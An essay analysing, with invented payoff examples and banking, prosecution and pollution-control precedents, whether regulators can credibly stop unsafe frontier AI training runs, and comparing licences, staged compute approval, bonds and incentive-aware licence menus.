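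Later labs must also be able to see what the regulator did. If it is lenient in private, its reputation survives, so the prospect of dealing with later labs gives it little reason to punish. The European Commission's technical talks with AI companies may produce useful information but conceal any leniency. Requiring regulators to publish their reasons for closing a case would make leniency more damaging to their reputations. Observers must also be able to recognise leniency. A regulator that concludes a flaw is harmless may be right or may be looking for an excuse, and outsiders often can't tell which.

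The most serious mismatch is that the reputation models assume equal stakes in every round, whereas one training run could matter more than all the later ones. If the regulator loses ten times as much as usual by stopping a run, the threshold for δ rises from 31% to 82%, as the earlier table shows. An AI model that could take over most AI research might also leave the regulator with little influence over whatever came next. The regulator would then have little reason to protect its reputation, like the chain store in the last town. A large enough expected harm would still make the stop order credible without reputation. But if the AI model's benefits grew as fast as its dangers, the regulator would not stop the run that worried it most.

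### Threats that leave something to chance

A stop order can deter a lab without being certain. Schelling gives a general formula for the smallest probability that works. Let the target get 0 by complying, 1 by defying the threat without punishment, and −X if the threatener punishes it. The threat succeeds if the probability of punishment exceeds

1/(1 + X).

In the invented example, a lab that violates and gets away with it earns 1.5 more than it would by complying. A stop order leaves it 5.5 worse off than complying, so X is 5.5/1.5, or about 3.7, and the required probability of a stop order is 21%. Because the regulator detects only half of all violations, the required probability after detection is 43%, the figure used above.

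Schelling argues for threatening only a chance of punishment because any threat may fail. If a lab makes an honest mistake, a regulator that always issues a stop order loses 2, whereas one that does so 43% of the time loses 0.86 on average. Schelling also shows that a chance of a large punishment works much like the certainty of a smaller one. A stop order takes 7 from the lab, and 43% of that is 3, the same as the fine needed to deter it. A fine destroys nothing, so a regulator that could impose one that large would not need to punish at random. Random punishment is useful mainly where the law caps fines too low or the lab can't pay.

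But the regulator can't create this risk by announcing that it might stop the run. At the violation node, forbearance is worth 2 and the lottery only 1.14, so the regulator would cancel the lottery. Schelling concludes that the final decision must be partly outside the threatener's control. In his example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who speeds up until a crash is a real danger and tells the hitchhiker to throw the gun out of the window. Neither wants a crash, but both know that driving this fast could cause one.

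A regulator could start a process that others might finish. If it sues, a judge decides the remedy. If it investigates, it may uncover documents that prompt private lawsuits or new laws. Even a temporary pause could end a run if key engineers left or customers moved to a rival. The regulator usually keeps some control, because it can settle a case or lift a pause, and a lab would take that into account.

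In the invented example, suppose again that the regulator doesn't know whether a flaw is repairable. It gets 3 by ordering repairs at once and 4 by investigating first. If pausing the run to investigate has a probability r of ending it, investigating is worth 4(1 − r), so the regulator accepts a risk of up to 25%. But deterring a lab that knows its flaw can't be repaired takes a risk of 43%. If the regulator detected 90% of violations instead of half, a risk of 24% would deter the lab, and the regulator would accept it. Leaving something to chance is therefore more promising for a regulator that is good at finding violations.

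Such a threat also has an advantage over a reputation for punishing, which a regulator can destroy by letting one violation go unpunished. Schelling points out that someone who survives a round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the game is safe. Likewise, if one investigation ends without a stop order, the next lab still faces a similar risk, provided the risk was real and the regulator didn't quietly remove it.

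### People who pay to punish

The calculations so far assume that an ordinary regulator gets no satisfaction from punishing, but many people evidently do. The best-known evidence is an experiment published in 2002 by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which participants played a game about contributing to a common pot.

*Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* sets out the payoffs of the standard game. Four players receive 20 units each and decide how much to put in the pot. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. If everyone puts in everything, each player ends up with 32. If one keeps his 20 while the others contribute theirs, he gets 44 and they get 24. The players then see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each unit spent on punishment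 usually costs its target about three.

Fehr and Gächter kept moving players into new groups, so nobody could benefit later from punishing a free rider. Players still paid to punish free riders, and cooperation flourished. It broke down when the experimenters removed the option to punish. Backward induction predicts that purely selfish players would never pay to punish, and would therefore never contribute.

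Punishment does not seem to depend on players wanting to teach others a lesson. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes a version that hid punishment until the end of the experiment, which made no significant difference to how much people punished. Punishers don't have to be public-spirited either. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, classified people by their disposition to cooperate and found that those inclined to free ride on others' contributions still punished.

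In the invented example, a stop order looks similar to these punishments because the regulator loses 2 and the lab loses 7, a ratio of 1 to 3.5. But *Enforcement of Fairness Norms by Punishment* argues that the usual ratio of 1 to 3 makes punishment more powerful than it is in the real world, and its experiment adds ratios of 1 to 1 and 2 to 1. If the regulator lost a further 3 in competition with China, the ratio would be 1 to 1.4.

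Regulators are also unlike most of these players in that they are not the victims. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* compares people who were treated unfairly with people who only watched it happen. The observers punished less often and spent less on it. They punished unfair behaviour even in secret, which suggests a desire for retribution, but punished more when they could do it openly.

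An observer may also have something to gain or lose. Chen, Lian and Zheng (2023), in *Self-serving reward and punishment*, varied whether the observer's interests matched or conflicted with those of the person they could punish. Observers' self-interest moved their punishments away from the level that others considered legitimate. A government that uses a lab's models or expects tax revenue from it has such interests.

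The stakes in these experiments are also tiny. In *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, the 20 units were worth about one euro. An official who stopped a run would impose a loss of billions, but almost all of it would fall on other people, which could make officials more willing than the students to punish out of anger. But the students could act within minutes of an insult, while an agency has to collect evidence, consult lawyers and prepare for a court challenge, partly because these steps help prevent officials from acting in anger.

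But organisations can pass on a habit of punishing. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, ran a similar game with successive groups of ten students. In one experiment, each new group read advice from the group before it, and in another, some members of the earlier group returned. Punishment was more effective when more people joined in, and the groups learned to coordinate it over these generations. An agency's precedents and senior staff might likewise preserve a habit of punishing after a change of leadership. These experiments are far from showing that an agency would destroy a valuable model, and a government that wanted such an agency might have to appoint officials who already favoured tough penalties.

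### Anger after a disaster

Public anger could give even a reluctant regulator a reason to punish. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* reviews experiments in which researchers made people angry and found that they punished more. In the invented example, anger would make a stop order credible if the political benefit of punishing the lab were worth more than 2 to the regulator. A benefit that large is much easier to imagine after a disaster than when inspectors have found a missing safeguard in a model that has hurt nobody.

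Public anger that comes only after a disaster is a weak deterrent. Suppose again that a violation has a 6% chance of causing a disaster costing 100, and that the regulator punishes an unrepairable violation only if the disaster happens. If public anger then makes the lab withdraw its model before it has earned anything, the lab loses 8. Its expected loss is 0.48, less than the 1.5 it gains by leaving out the safeguards. To deter the lab, the loss after a disaster would have to exceed 25, which is more than many labs could pay.

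While the anger lasted, the next labs could expect voters to accept the loss of a valuable model, and those labs might see a regulator that had stopped the first lab as strict. A disaster could therefore make stop orders credible for several later runs, even though the threat had failed to prevent the disaster.

This effect might not last long. *Communicating emotions* found that people punished less after communicating their feelings, so a public hearing or an angry speech by a minister could replace a penalty. Compensation might also reduce the demand for punishment. *Altruistic punishment is connected to trait anger, not trait altruism* found that when people can compensate the victim, those who still punish tend to be angry people rather than altruistic ones. Procedures are also slow, and even California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack took nearly four months. If public anger fades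 within weeks, an agency working at that pace will have lost its extra motive by the time it decides.

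## Evidence from banking and pollution control

No regulator has yet had to decide whether to destroy a frontier model, but prosecutors and bank supervisors have often dealt with firms whose closure would have hurt many people besides the owners. Environmental agencies have the opposite problem, because their penalties are often too small to deter firms.

### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. As Enron's troubles became public in 2001, Andersen told employees to destroy documents under its document retention policy. The US Justice Department indicted the firm in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstructing an official proceeding that June. The largest possible fine was only $500,000. But clients left in large numbers after the indictment, and a convicted firm could no longer audit companies listed in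 the United States. Andersen had employed about 28,000 people in the country, and nearly all of them had to find other work.

Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) because the trial judge had not properly explained the crime to the jury. The Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005) summarises the ruling as holding that the law applied only to people conscious of wrongdoing. Legal experts told the New York Times that the court had not settled whether Andersen acted with criminal intent. Hasnas's *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* points out that the reversal could not revive the firm. A stop order carries the same risk of an irreversible mistake. A court can make the state repay a fine, but it can restore a stopped training run only if someone has kept the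 model's weights.

The Andersen case shows that a government will sometimes take a step that destroys a large firm. It is weaker evidence that a government would destroy one deliberately, because Andersen's clients did most of the damage by leaving. They could leave easily because four other large accounting firms offered the same service, so r, the share of the lost value that rivals can replace, was high.

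After Andersen collapsed, r was lower for each of the four remaining firms. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. The Justice Department let it pay $456 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends criminal charges while a company meets certain conditions. Many observers thought prosecutors feared reducing the four firms to three.

The Justice Department had signed only a few such agreements with companies each year before Andersen collapsed, and by 2007 it was signing dozens. The increase fits the idea that the collapse made prosecutors more cautious, but doesn't prove it. Without an agreement, prosecutors might have dropped some of these cases rather than brought charges. Convictions also remained more common than agreements, although most of the convicted companies were small. And in 1999, before the Andersen case, Deputy Attorney General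 Eric Holder had already written a memo telling prosecutors to consider the harm that charges might do to innocent employees and shareholders.

### HSBC

Holder was attorney general when the department faced a similar choice about HSBC, a British bank with a large American subsidiary. At least $881 million in drug money had passed through the subsidiary, some of it from Mexico's Sinaloa cartel. HSBC had also helped customers in Iran, Cuba and other countries evade American sanctions. In December 2012 it admitted these violations and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, accepting an outside monitor and promising better controls. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, it forfeited $1.256 billion. Corporate Crime Reporter's *HSBC to Pay $1.9 Billion, Gets Monitor and Prosecution Deferred* lists another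 $665 million in civil penalties.

This was in effect an order to fix the problems and pay a fine. One analyst estimated the payment at about five weeks of the bank's income, and HSBC's share price rose on the day of the announcement.

The fullest account of the decision is the House Financial Services Committee's *Too Big to Jail* (2016). Republican staff wrote it about a Democratic administration, and the committee never formally adopted it. It also relies on Treasury emails, because the Justice Department did not hand over its records. But the emails are specific about what officials told each other.

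By early September 2012, the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended that HSBC plead guilty. A plea would have required the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the bank's American charter. On September 10, the British finance minister, George Osborne, warned the Federal Reserve and the Treasury that prosecuting a bank like HSBC could spread financial panic. The next day, British regulators told American officials that HSBC was the world's second most important bank for financial stability, and that even a threat to its charter could cause a global disaster. Senior Justice officials said they wanted to understand the consequences better. On November 7, Attorney General Eric Holder offered the bank a deferred prosecution agreement.

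He offered it on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis, with a deadline of November 14. HSBC kept negotiating until December 11 and won significant changes. In the first version, an executive with a failing score for compliance lost the whole year's bonus. The final version applied only to senior executives and said they "could" lose it. The deadline was not a credible threat because the department evidently wanted to avoid prosecuting HSBC, which was the alternative to a deal.

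In March 2013 Holder told the Senate that the size of some banks made it "difficult for us to prosecute them" when there were signs that charges would hurt the national or even the world economy. In May he told the House that his words had been misconstrued and that "banks are not too big to jail." The House Financial Services Committee staff concluded that his first statement was the accurate one.

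Officials also seem to have had little idea how much damage charging HSBC would do. The day after Holder's Senate testimony, a Treasury official told senators that the Justice Department had asked about the likely impact, and that the Treasury could not offer "any meaningful assessment". The most alarming predictions in the emails came from the government and regulators of HSBC's home country, who had their own reasons to protect the bank.

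Backward induction gives another reason to doubt those predictions. A guilty plea would not have closed the bank by itself. The Comptroller would have had to call a hearing and then decide to revoke the charter, and presumably would not have revoked it if that meant a global disaster. The danger was that customers and other banks might flee before the Comptroller decided, as Andersen's clients had.

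Later evidence suggests that prosecutors overestimated this danger. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked at publicly traded companies convicted of federal crimes from 2001 to 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Prosecutors may have chosen companies that could survive one, so his result is weaker evidence about the companies they spared. But Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014, several other large banks followed in 2015, and none collapsed as a result. Regulators had let them keep their licences, which removed the consequence that might have closed a bank. That made the threat of conviction credible, but it also made conviction a milder penalty.

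Fear of a collapse can't fully explain the HSBC case. Prosecutors didn't charge any executives either, although trying individuals would have put the bank's charter at much less risk. They may have lacked proof of what particular people knew.

Regulators also differed in how much they had to lose. Federal agencies rushed at what one Treasury official called "alarming speed" to finish before New York's Department of Financial Services did. That August, the state agency had settled with another British bank, Standard Chartered, over transactions with Iran worth at least $250 billion. A state regulator that worries less about international finance can apparently speed up a federal case. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could put similar pressure on the Federal Trade Commission.

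### Why supervisors leave failing banks open

Bank supervisors face this choice more often than prosecutors do. When a bank has lost most of its capital (the difference between what it owns and what it owes), its shareholders have little left to lose. They gain if a risky loan pays off, and the government's deposit insurance covers much of the loss if it doesn't. A supervisor could stop this risk-taking by closing the bank, but that would mean recognising the losses and disrupting borrowers immediately.

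Mailath and Mester (1994), in *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*, treat this as a problem of time consistency, in which the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out later. The supervisor wants banks to expect closure if they take too much risk. But once a bank has taken that risk, the supervisor compares the cost of closing it with the expected cost of leaving it open, and may prefer to leave it open. The bank foresees this when it chooses its risks. The model assumes full information and no bailouts, so the supervisor may leave a risky bank open even if the bank hasn't hidden its condition and the state hasn't promised to rescue it.

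*Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions* lists other explanations for forbearance: malfeasance by regulators, a conflict of interest between the regulator and the taxpayer, and the value of waiting when closure is irreversible. Waiting is the most defensible of these, since a supervisor that leaves a bank open today can still close it next month. For an AI regulator, waiting would be self-defeating, because its incentive to stop a run weakens as the lab spends more. In the invented example, the regulator would stop a run with an unrepairable flaw if the lab had spent 1.5 on it. If the regulator waits for better evidence until the lab has spent 2.5, spending will have passed the crossover at 2, and the regulator will let the run finish even if the evidence turns out exactly as it expected.

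American bank supervisors preferred gentle methods in the 1980s. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a philosophy of working informally with banks that all three federal regulators shared. GAO examined 72 banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards. In about half of the cases, supervision neither raised capital nor corrected the underlying problem. GAO judged that 37 of the 72 cases called for stronger action. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, though regulators may have used those powers where they expected them to work.

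### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed a similar weakness in the socialist economies of the 1970s. Factory managers knew the state would cover their losses, so they gave little thought to profit. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. Most explanations for it were political, such as governments wanting to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) gives a purely economic explanation, using a model with almost the same structure as the game between the regulator and the lab.

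A bank lends to an entrepreneur who needs one unit of money per period. A good project is finished after one period, while a poor one needs a second period and a second unit. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has, but the bank learns this only after it has spent the first unit. Suppose a poor project returns 1.5 if completed and nothing otherwise. The bank would not have funded it knowing that the total cost was 2. But once the first unit is spent, finishing the project costs only 1 more and returns 1.5, so the bank pays. The same happens for any return between 1 and 2.

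The entrepreneur gains privately from a completed project, for instance in reputation, and loses if the bank stops it halfway. She would not apply if she believed the bank would refuse more money and stop it. Because she expects the bank to provide the money, she applies, and the bank loses 0.5 on the project.

The next table compares this with the invented run that has a flaw nobody can repair. That run's net value is 9 minus an expected harm of 6, or 3.

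| | Poor project | Invented unsafe run |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost | 2 | 5 |
| Value once finished, net of harm | 1.5 | 3 |
| Gain or loss if approved at the start | −0.5 | −2 |
| Spending at which stopping no longer pays | 0.5 | 2 |
| Spending when the decision comes | 1 | 4 |
| Gain from letting it finish | 0.5 | 2 |

The crossover formula, cost plus harm minus value, gives both figures in the fourth row. The bank has spent its own money in one case and the lab has in the other, but this doesn't affect the result because neither can recover the money.

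Dewatripont and Maskin also compare a bank that cares only about its own profit with a state lender that also counts the entrepreneur's benefit. The state lender refinances more readily, just as a regulator that counts the lab's profits is more willing to let a run finish. They add in a footnote that legal threats against the entrepreneur may not help, because a threat to jail her is not very credible if she is needed to finish the project. A threat to jail a lab's engineers might likewise lack credibility if the government wanted the model they were building.

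Their remedy is to divide the money between two banks with one unit each. The first bank can raise a poor project's return by monitoring it closely, but the second bank can't see whether it has done so. To get the second unit, the first bank has to promise the second bank part of the return, so it gains less from monitoring and does less of it. This lowers the project's expected return. If that return falls below 1, nobody pays for the second period, which makes the threat to stop funding credible, and entrepreneurs with poor projects stop applying.

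A simpler version of the argument is that a rescue is harder to arrange when two lenders must agree to it than when one can decide alone. Requiring several agencies to approve leniency might have a similar effect on AI enforcement, but HSBC is a discouraging example, because several agencies had to coordinate and they all settled on the same day. The remedy also has a drawback in the model, because small lenders turn away slow projects that would have been very profitable, and good entrepreneurs switch to quicker, less valuable work. A regulator that stopped every run with an unresolved flaw would similarly prevent some worthwhile AI models from being finished.

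### Prompt corrective action

In 1991, Congress tried to remove bank supervisors' discretion. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) explains that Congress was responding to weak oversight during the bank and thrift crisis of the 1980s. GAO had proposed a "tripwire" system, in which specific signs of trouble would require prompt and forceful action. The law that followed, known as prompt corrective action, requires supervisors to take set steps as a bank's capital falls. The table gives the main triggers that applied during the 2008 financial crisis. Banks could also fall into the first two categories by missing other capital ratios.

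| Category | Main trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalised | Total capital below 8% of assets, weighted by risk | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, may not pay dividends and faces limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Total capital below 6% of risk-weighted assets | The supervisor must also take stronger steps, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
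| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The supervisor must put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless it documents that another course is better |

The last trigger comes before the bank runs out of capital. If its accounts were accurate, a bank closed with 2% capital left could repay all its depositors at no loss to the insurance fund.

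More than 300 insured banks failed between 2007 and mid-2011, at an estimated cost to the fund of almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). That is nearly $200 million per bank. GAO found that, relative to their size, banks that went through the required steps before failing cost the fund about as much as failed banks that did not.

A joint review published by the Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's inspector general, found that supervisors had applied the law appropriately. It blamed the law's dependence on capital and the speed of the downturn. American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* reports GAO's finding that capital lags behind other signs of trouble. Capital falls only when a bank writes down its bad loans, and the bank's managers have considerable influence over the timing. By the time reported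 capital fell to 2%, true capital was often well below zero.

Yet *Supervising failing banks* (2026), an empirical study of American bank supervision, finds that supervisors identify failing banks before the banks fail. Supervisors therefore tended to know earlier than the automatic rule could act, because the rule relied on a number that arrived late. But they also had discretion, so they could hesitate.

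The law also left regulators more room for judgement than its name suggests. *Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions* notes that the law requires them to deal with troubled banks in the least costly way but gives them a large degree of discretion over how. A reluctant supervisor deciding what is "least costly" can end up making the same calculation that led to forbearance in the first place.

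Prompt corrective action therefore made supervisors more willing to act but did less to improve their timing. Mandatory triggers for AI would have to take effect before the crossover, and a lab might be able to influence its safety test results as much as a bank can influence its loan values.

### Harrington's paradox

Pollution control seems to contradict deterrence theory in the opposite direction. According to *Regulatory Dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it sees, and a firm that it does pursue can expect a penalty that is small compared with the cost of complying. Firms nevertheless comply much of the time.

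The economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988, which Cason and Gangadharan (2006) describe in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. The regulator divides firms into a lenient group, with few inspections and light fines, and a strict group, with more inspections and heavier fines. A firm caught violating moves to the strict group, and a firm found complying there can return to the lenient one. A firm's behaviour today therefore affects both today's fine and how closely the regulator watches it later. Harrington called this extra incentive leverage.

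For example, suppose the invented lab trains one model after another, an inspection always detects a violation if there is one, and the only consequence is a repair order costing 2. The regulator inspects 30% of runs in the lenient group and 70% in the strict group. Leaving out the safeguards saves 1.5, so the lab gains an average of 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 from a violation in the lenient group and 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1 in the strict group. If its conduct on one run had no effect on later runs, the lab would violate in both groups.

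But a lab in the strict group that complies has a 70% chance of an inspection that sends it back to the lenient group, where it can gain another 0.9. That chance is worth up to 0.63, more than the 0.1 the lab could gain by violating now. So it complies in the strict group and violates in the lenient one. The regulator can get more compliance by returning a lab to the lenient group after only one in four clean inspections, chosen at random. These results hold as long as the lab values the next run at least half as much as the present one.

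| Inspection rule (invented example) | Runs inspected | Runs with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate for every lab | 42% | None |
| Two groups, release after any clean inspection | 42% | 30% |
| Two groups, release after one in four clean inspections | 55% | 63% |
| Same rate for every lab | Just over 75% | All |

Leverage is attractive to regulators that can impose only small penalties, including the state attorneys general who enforce American AI laws. But it also requires the regulator to commit to its inspection rule. In this example, every lab in the strict group complies and every lab in the lenient group violates, yet the regulator inspects the strict group more than twice as often. A regulator that decided afresh each time would inspect the lenient group more often, and the incentive to comply would disappear. Harrington's model shows how small fines can work if the regulator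 follows its announced rule, but it does not explain why the regulator would do so.

Tests of the model have had mixed results. In Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory experiment, participants moved between two such groups, and their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. A model in which people make mistakes fitted their behaviour better. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, argues that Harrington's result depends heavily on all firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs. The result may not hold without those assumptions, and an AI regulator would be unlikely to know a lab's costs.

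Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA escalates enforcement by labelling serious or repeat offenders high-priority violators, who face more scrutiny and higher fines. One plant had its fine doubled because of this status, although the release was much like its earlier ones. The plant lost the status in 2013, after two separate investments in pollution control. Economists who modelled plants' decisions to make such investments estimate that without escalating enforcement, there would be many more high-priority violators and much more pollution. Escalation also suits a regulator that dislikes imposing fines, because the prospect of worse treatment provides part of the deterrence.

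Data from Norway make the puzzle smaller. Much as in Harrington's account, authorities there inspect firms less than once a year and seldom fine the violators they find, and serious violations are fairly rare. But minor violations are common, and the authorities tolerate them while credibly threatening harsh punishment for serious ones, so firms mostly behave as the standard theory of deterrence predicts. *Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation, in which an agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. This would look like weak enforcement to an outsider who saw only the tolerated violations.

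*Profiting from Pollution* uses the EPA's own method to estimate what firms gained and lost in every civil enforcement action under the Clean Air Act against stationary polluters, such as power plants and refineries. In aggregate, the firms profited from breaking the law even after paying penalties. These firms chose to violate and got caught, so they probably had more to gain than the average firm. Still, the penalties were too small to offset their gains, just as the American state penalties would be for a lab that saves $200 million by skipping safety work.

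### Fewer firms and no agreed measure

Bank capital and smokestack emissions can be measured in standard units. Managers can manipulate the figures, and reported capital in particular lags behind a bank's actual condition, but a supervisor and a bank usually agree on what a 2% capital ratio means. There is no standard unit for the danger of an AI model, and experts disagree about which tests matter and how worrying a bad result is, so a regulator that wants to be lenient can find a respectable argument for it. If bank supervisors hesitated when they had audited accounts, an AI regulator with disputed test results is likely to hesitate more.

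The number of regulated firms also matters. With more than 300 bank failures, reviewers could compare outcomes and find that the triggers came too late. The EPA oversees thousands of plants, so it can learn from its mistakes, and treating one plant more strictly barely affects the economy. Only a handful of labs train frontier models, so an AI regulator might have to judge its policy from two or three cases. Harrington's scheme would be dangerous with so few, because it deliberately leaves firms in the lenient group free to violate. That may be tolerable when the result is a little extra pollution, but not when a single training run could do great harm.

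Closing a bank also destroys less than a stop order would. When an American bank fails, the deposit insurer usually sells its deposits and many of its loans to a healthier bank, often over a weekend, and customers can use their accounts again on Monday. Even so, supervisors put off closures. Transferring an AI model with an unrepairable flaw to a safer owner would not solve the problem, because the new owner would get the flaw too.

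## Deciding before the money is spent

In the invented example, the regulator lets the lab finish a model with an unrepairable flaw because the lab has already spent 4 of the 5 when the regulator decides. With the same preferences, the regulator would have refused the run at the start. Licences, staged approval, bonds and insurance settle matters early, when refusing would waste little money. Waiting periods and shutdown plans leave the decision until later but make refusal easier.

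### Licences

Under a licensing rule, a lab may not start a large run until the regulator approves its plan. In the invented example, approving an unsafe run is worth −2 to the public, while refusing is worth 0, or 2.5 if the lab comes back with a plan that includes safeguards. The regulator prefers to refuse, so the lab has good reason to expect a refusal.

The rule fails if a lab can start without a licence. If a lab trained in secret until it had spent 4, the regulator would rather let it finish. The law could make companies that rent out chips check for a licence first, but this would not stop a lab that owns its data centres.

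A lab may also leave out safeguards and hope the reviewers don't notice. Suppose reviewers notice missing safeguards half the time, and a refused lab can apply again at no cost. A lab that leaves the safeguards out of its first plan earns 3 if the reviewers miss this. If they notice, it adds the safeguards and earns 1.5. It earns 2.25 on average, more than the 1.5 from applying honestly, so every lab tries the unsafe plan first. A refusal would prevent this only if it cost the lab more than 1.5, its entire profit from a safe run. A regulator that wants the safe model built would be reluctant to impose such a large penalty.

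Uncertainty about a model's risk weakens a flat ban much more than it weakens a demand for safeguards. This partly answers the common objection that nobody can judge the risk of a model that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a run without safeguards has a probability u of doing 6 of harm and otherwise does none, so that approving it is worth 4 − 6u. If a refusal is final, the regulator refuses only when u is above about 67%. If the lab can come back with safeguards, the regulator refuses when u is above 25%. If the possible harm were 20, these thresholds would fall to 20% and 7.5%.

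An early refusal can also be wrong. If the run would have been harmless, a final refusal loses the public 4, while a demand for safeguards loses only the 1.5 that the lab spends on them. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the stakes of overregulating AI are "minuscule" compared with those of underregulating it, and that society is unlikely to stop AI development and then fail to restart it for a very long time. This argument depends on expecting very large harm. With the original numbers, a wrong approval loses 2, less than a wrong final refusal, but if the harm were 20, it would lose 16. A wrong refusal is still easier to correct than a wrong stop order, because the lab still has its money and can apply again.

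Better reviewers would reduce both kinds of error. IFP, an American think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models. One year at that minimum would cost less than 2% as much as the hypothetical training run.

### Releasing computing in stages

A lab can promise safeguards in its application and then leave them out, so a licence needs inspections to back it up. Under staged approval, the regulator releases computing power in steps and inspects the run before each new step. If the flaw can't be repaired, at least one thorough inspection has to happen before the crossover, which comes when the lab has spent 2 of the 5.

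Suppose the regulator inspects when the lab has spent 1.5. Letting the run continue is worth −0.5 to the public and stopping it is worth 0, so the regulator stops it and the lab loses the 1.5. With a 50% chance of detection, a violation earns the lab 0.75 on average, half of what it would earn by complying. A stop order at this stage is therefore credible and severe enough to deter violations.

The regulator should measure the steps by how much computing a lab has used rather than how much it has paid, since a lab can pay early. If experiments make up most of a project's cost, the first inspection should come before the final run begins.

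Some dangerous abilities appear only late in training, or afterwards, when engineers give the finished model new tools or teach it to reason for longer. If a flaw were equally likely to appear at any point in the run, it would appear before the crossover only 40% of the time. Staged approval doesn't solve this problem, so for later discoveries the regulator has to rely on repair orders, saved checkpoints or a delay before anyone uses the model.

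### Bonds

A bond is a deposit that the lab pays before the run and gets back only if an evaluator certifies the run as safe. A regulator may not bother to collect a fine, but it already holds the bond, so the lab loses the money unless somebody acts to return it.

Suppose the lab faces no other penalty. By violating, it earns 3 and loses the bond B with probability p, the chance that an unsafe run fails certification. By complying, it earns 1.5. The bond deters the lab if

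3 − pB < 1.5, or B > 1.5/p.

At p = 0.5, the bond must exceed 3. If the lab also expects to pay 2 for repairs when it fails, a bond above 1 is enough. The bond works even when the flaw can't be repaired, because the regulator can keep the money and still let the lab finish the model.

Evaluators will sometimes fail a safe run, with probability e. A compliant lab then expects to lose eB, so the bond must exceed 1.5/(p − e) to preserve the incentive to comply. The next table assumes that unsafe runs fail half the time.

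| Safe runs that fail (invented example) | Bond needed | Profit of a compliant lab |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 3.75 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 6 | 0 |

If evaluators fail more than a quarter of safe runs, no bond can both deter violations and keep compliant labs in business. A bond can therefore work only if the test fails unsafe runs more than twice as often as safe ones.

The evaluator's decision must also be credible. An evaluator who has to choose between certifying a doubtful model and costing a lab $3 billion will be under great pressure to certify it. The lab might also sue to recover the money, and the regulator might settle to avoid litigation. Placing the deposit with an independent trustee would help with the threat of a lawsuit but would not relieve the pressure on the evaluator.

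Bonds are hardest on new companies. In the invented example, a safe run costs 6.5, so a lab that must also post a bond of 3 needs 9.5. An established lab that could borrow the 3 for a year at 5% would pay 0.15 in interest. A start-up that raised it from investors who expect a 40% return would owe them 1.2, most of its profit, if the deposit earned no interest. But a bond can also penalize a lab that has no sales and too few assets to pay a large fine later.

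Exempting small companies would reduce the burden of compliance, but the exemption has to depend on more than revenue. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to a summary by BestHub. The spending test would cover a well-funded lab that hasn't sold anything yet. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them the burden.

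### Licences that unsafe providers would decline

Some regulators may be able to write licences so that unsafe companies choose not to apply. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which every provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence caps the provider's price according to how its model performs in tests. The regulator designs the menu so that a non-compliant provider can't expect to earn back the fee under any licence, while every compliant provider can profit under at least one.

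The bond can do the same. A lab that cannot comply earns 3 − 0.5B from an unsafe run, so a bond above 6 keeps it out. Compliant labs stay in if the evaluator fails fewer than a quarter of them. Singh and colleagues mention a similar contract, in which a provider starts with a credit and a non-compliant provider can expect penalties at least as large as the credit.

Their main result is that a suitable menu exists if, and apart from a technical condition only if, every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. Suppose a rule requires 75% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 95% for the first group and 65% for the second, and another model has the opposite scores. Both break the rule, but a provider that picks one of them at random for each query scores 80% for both groups and passes without improving either model.

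A regulator can close this loophole by banning such mixtures, but the ban will also exclude some compliant providers. Checklists are particularly vulnerable because a set of requirements can fail the condition even if each requirement meets it on its own.

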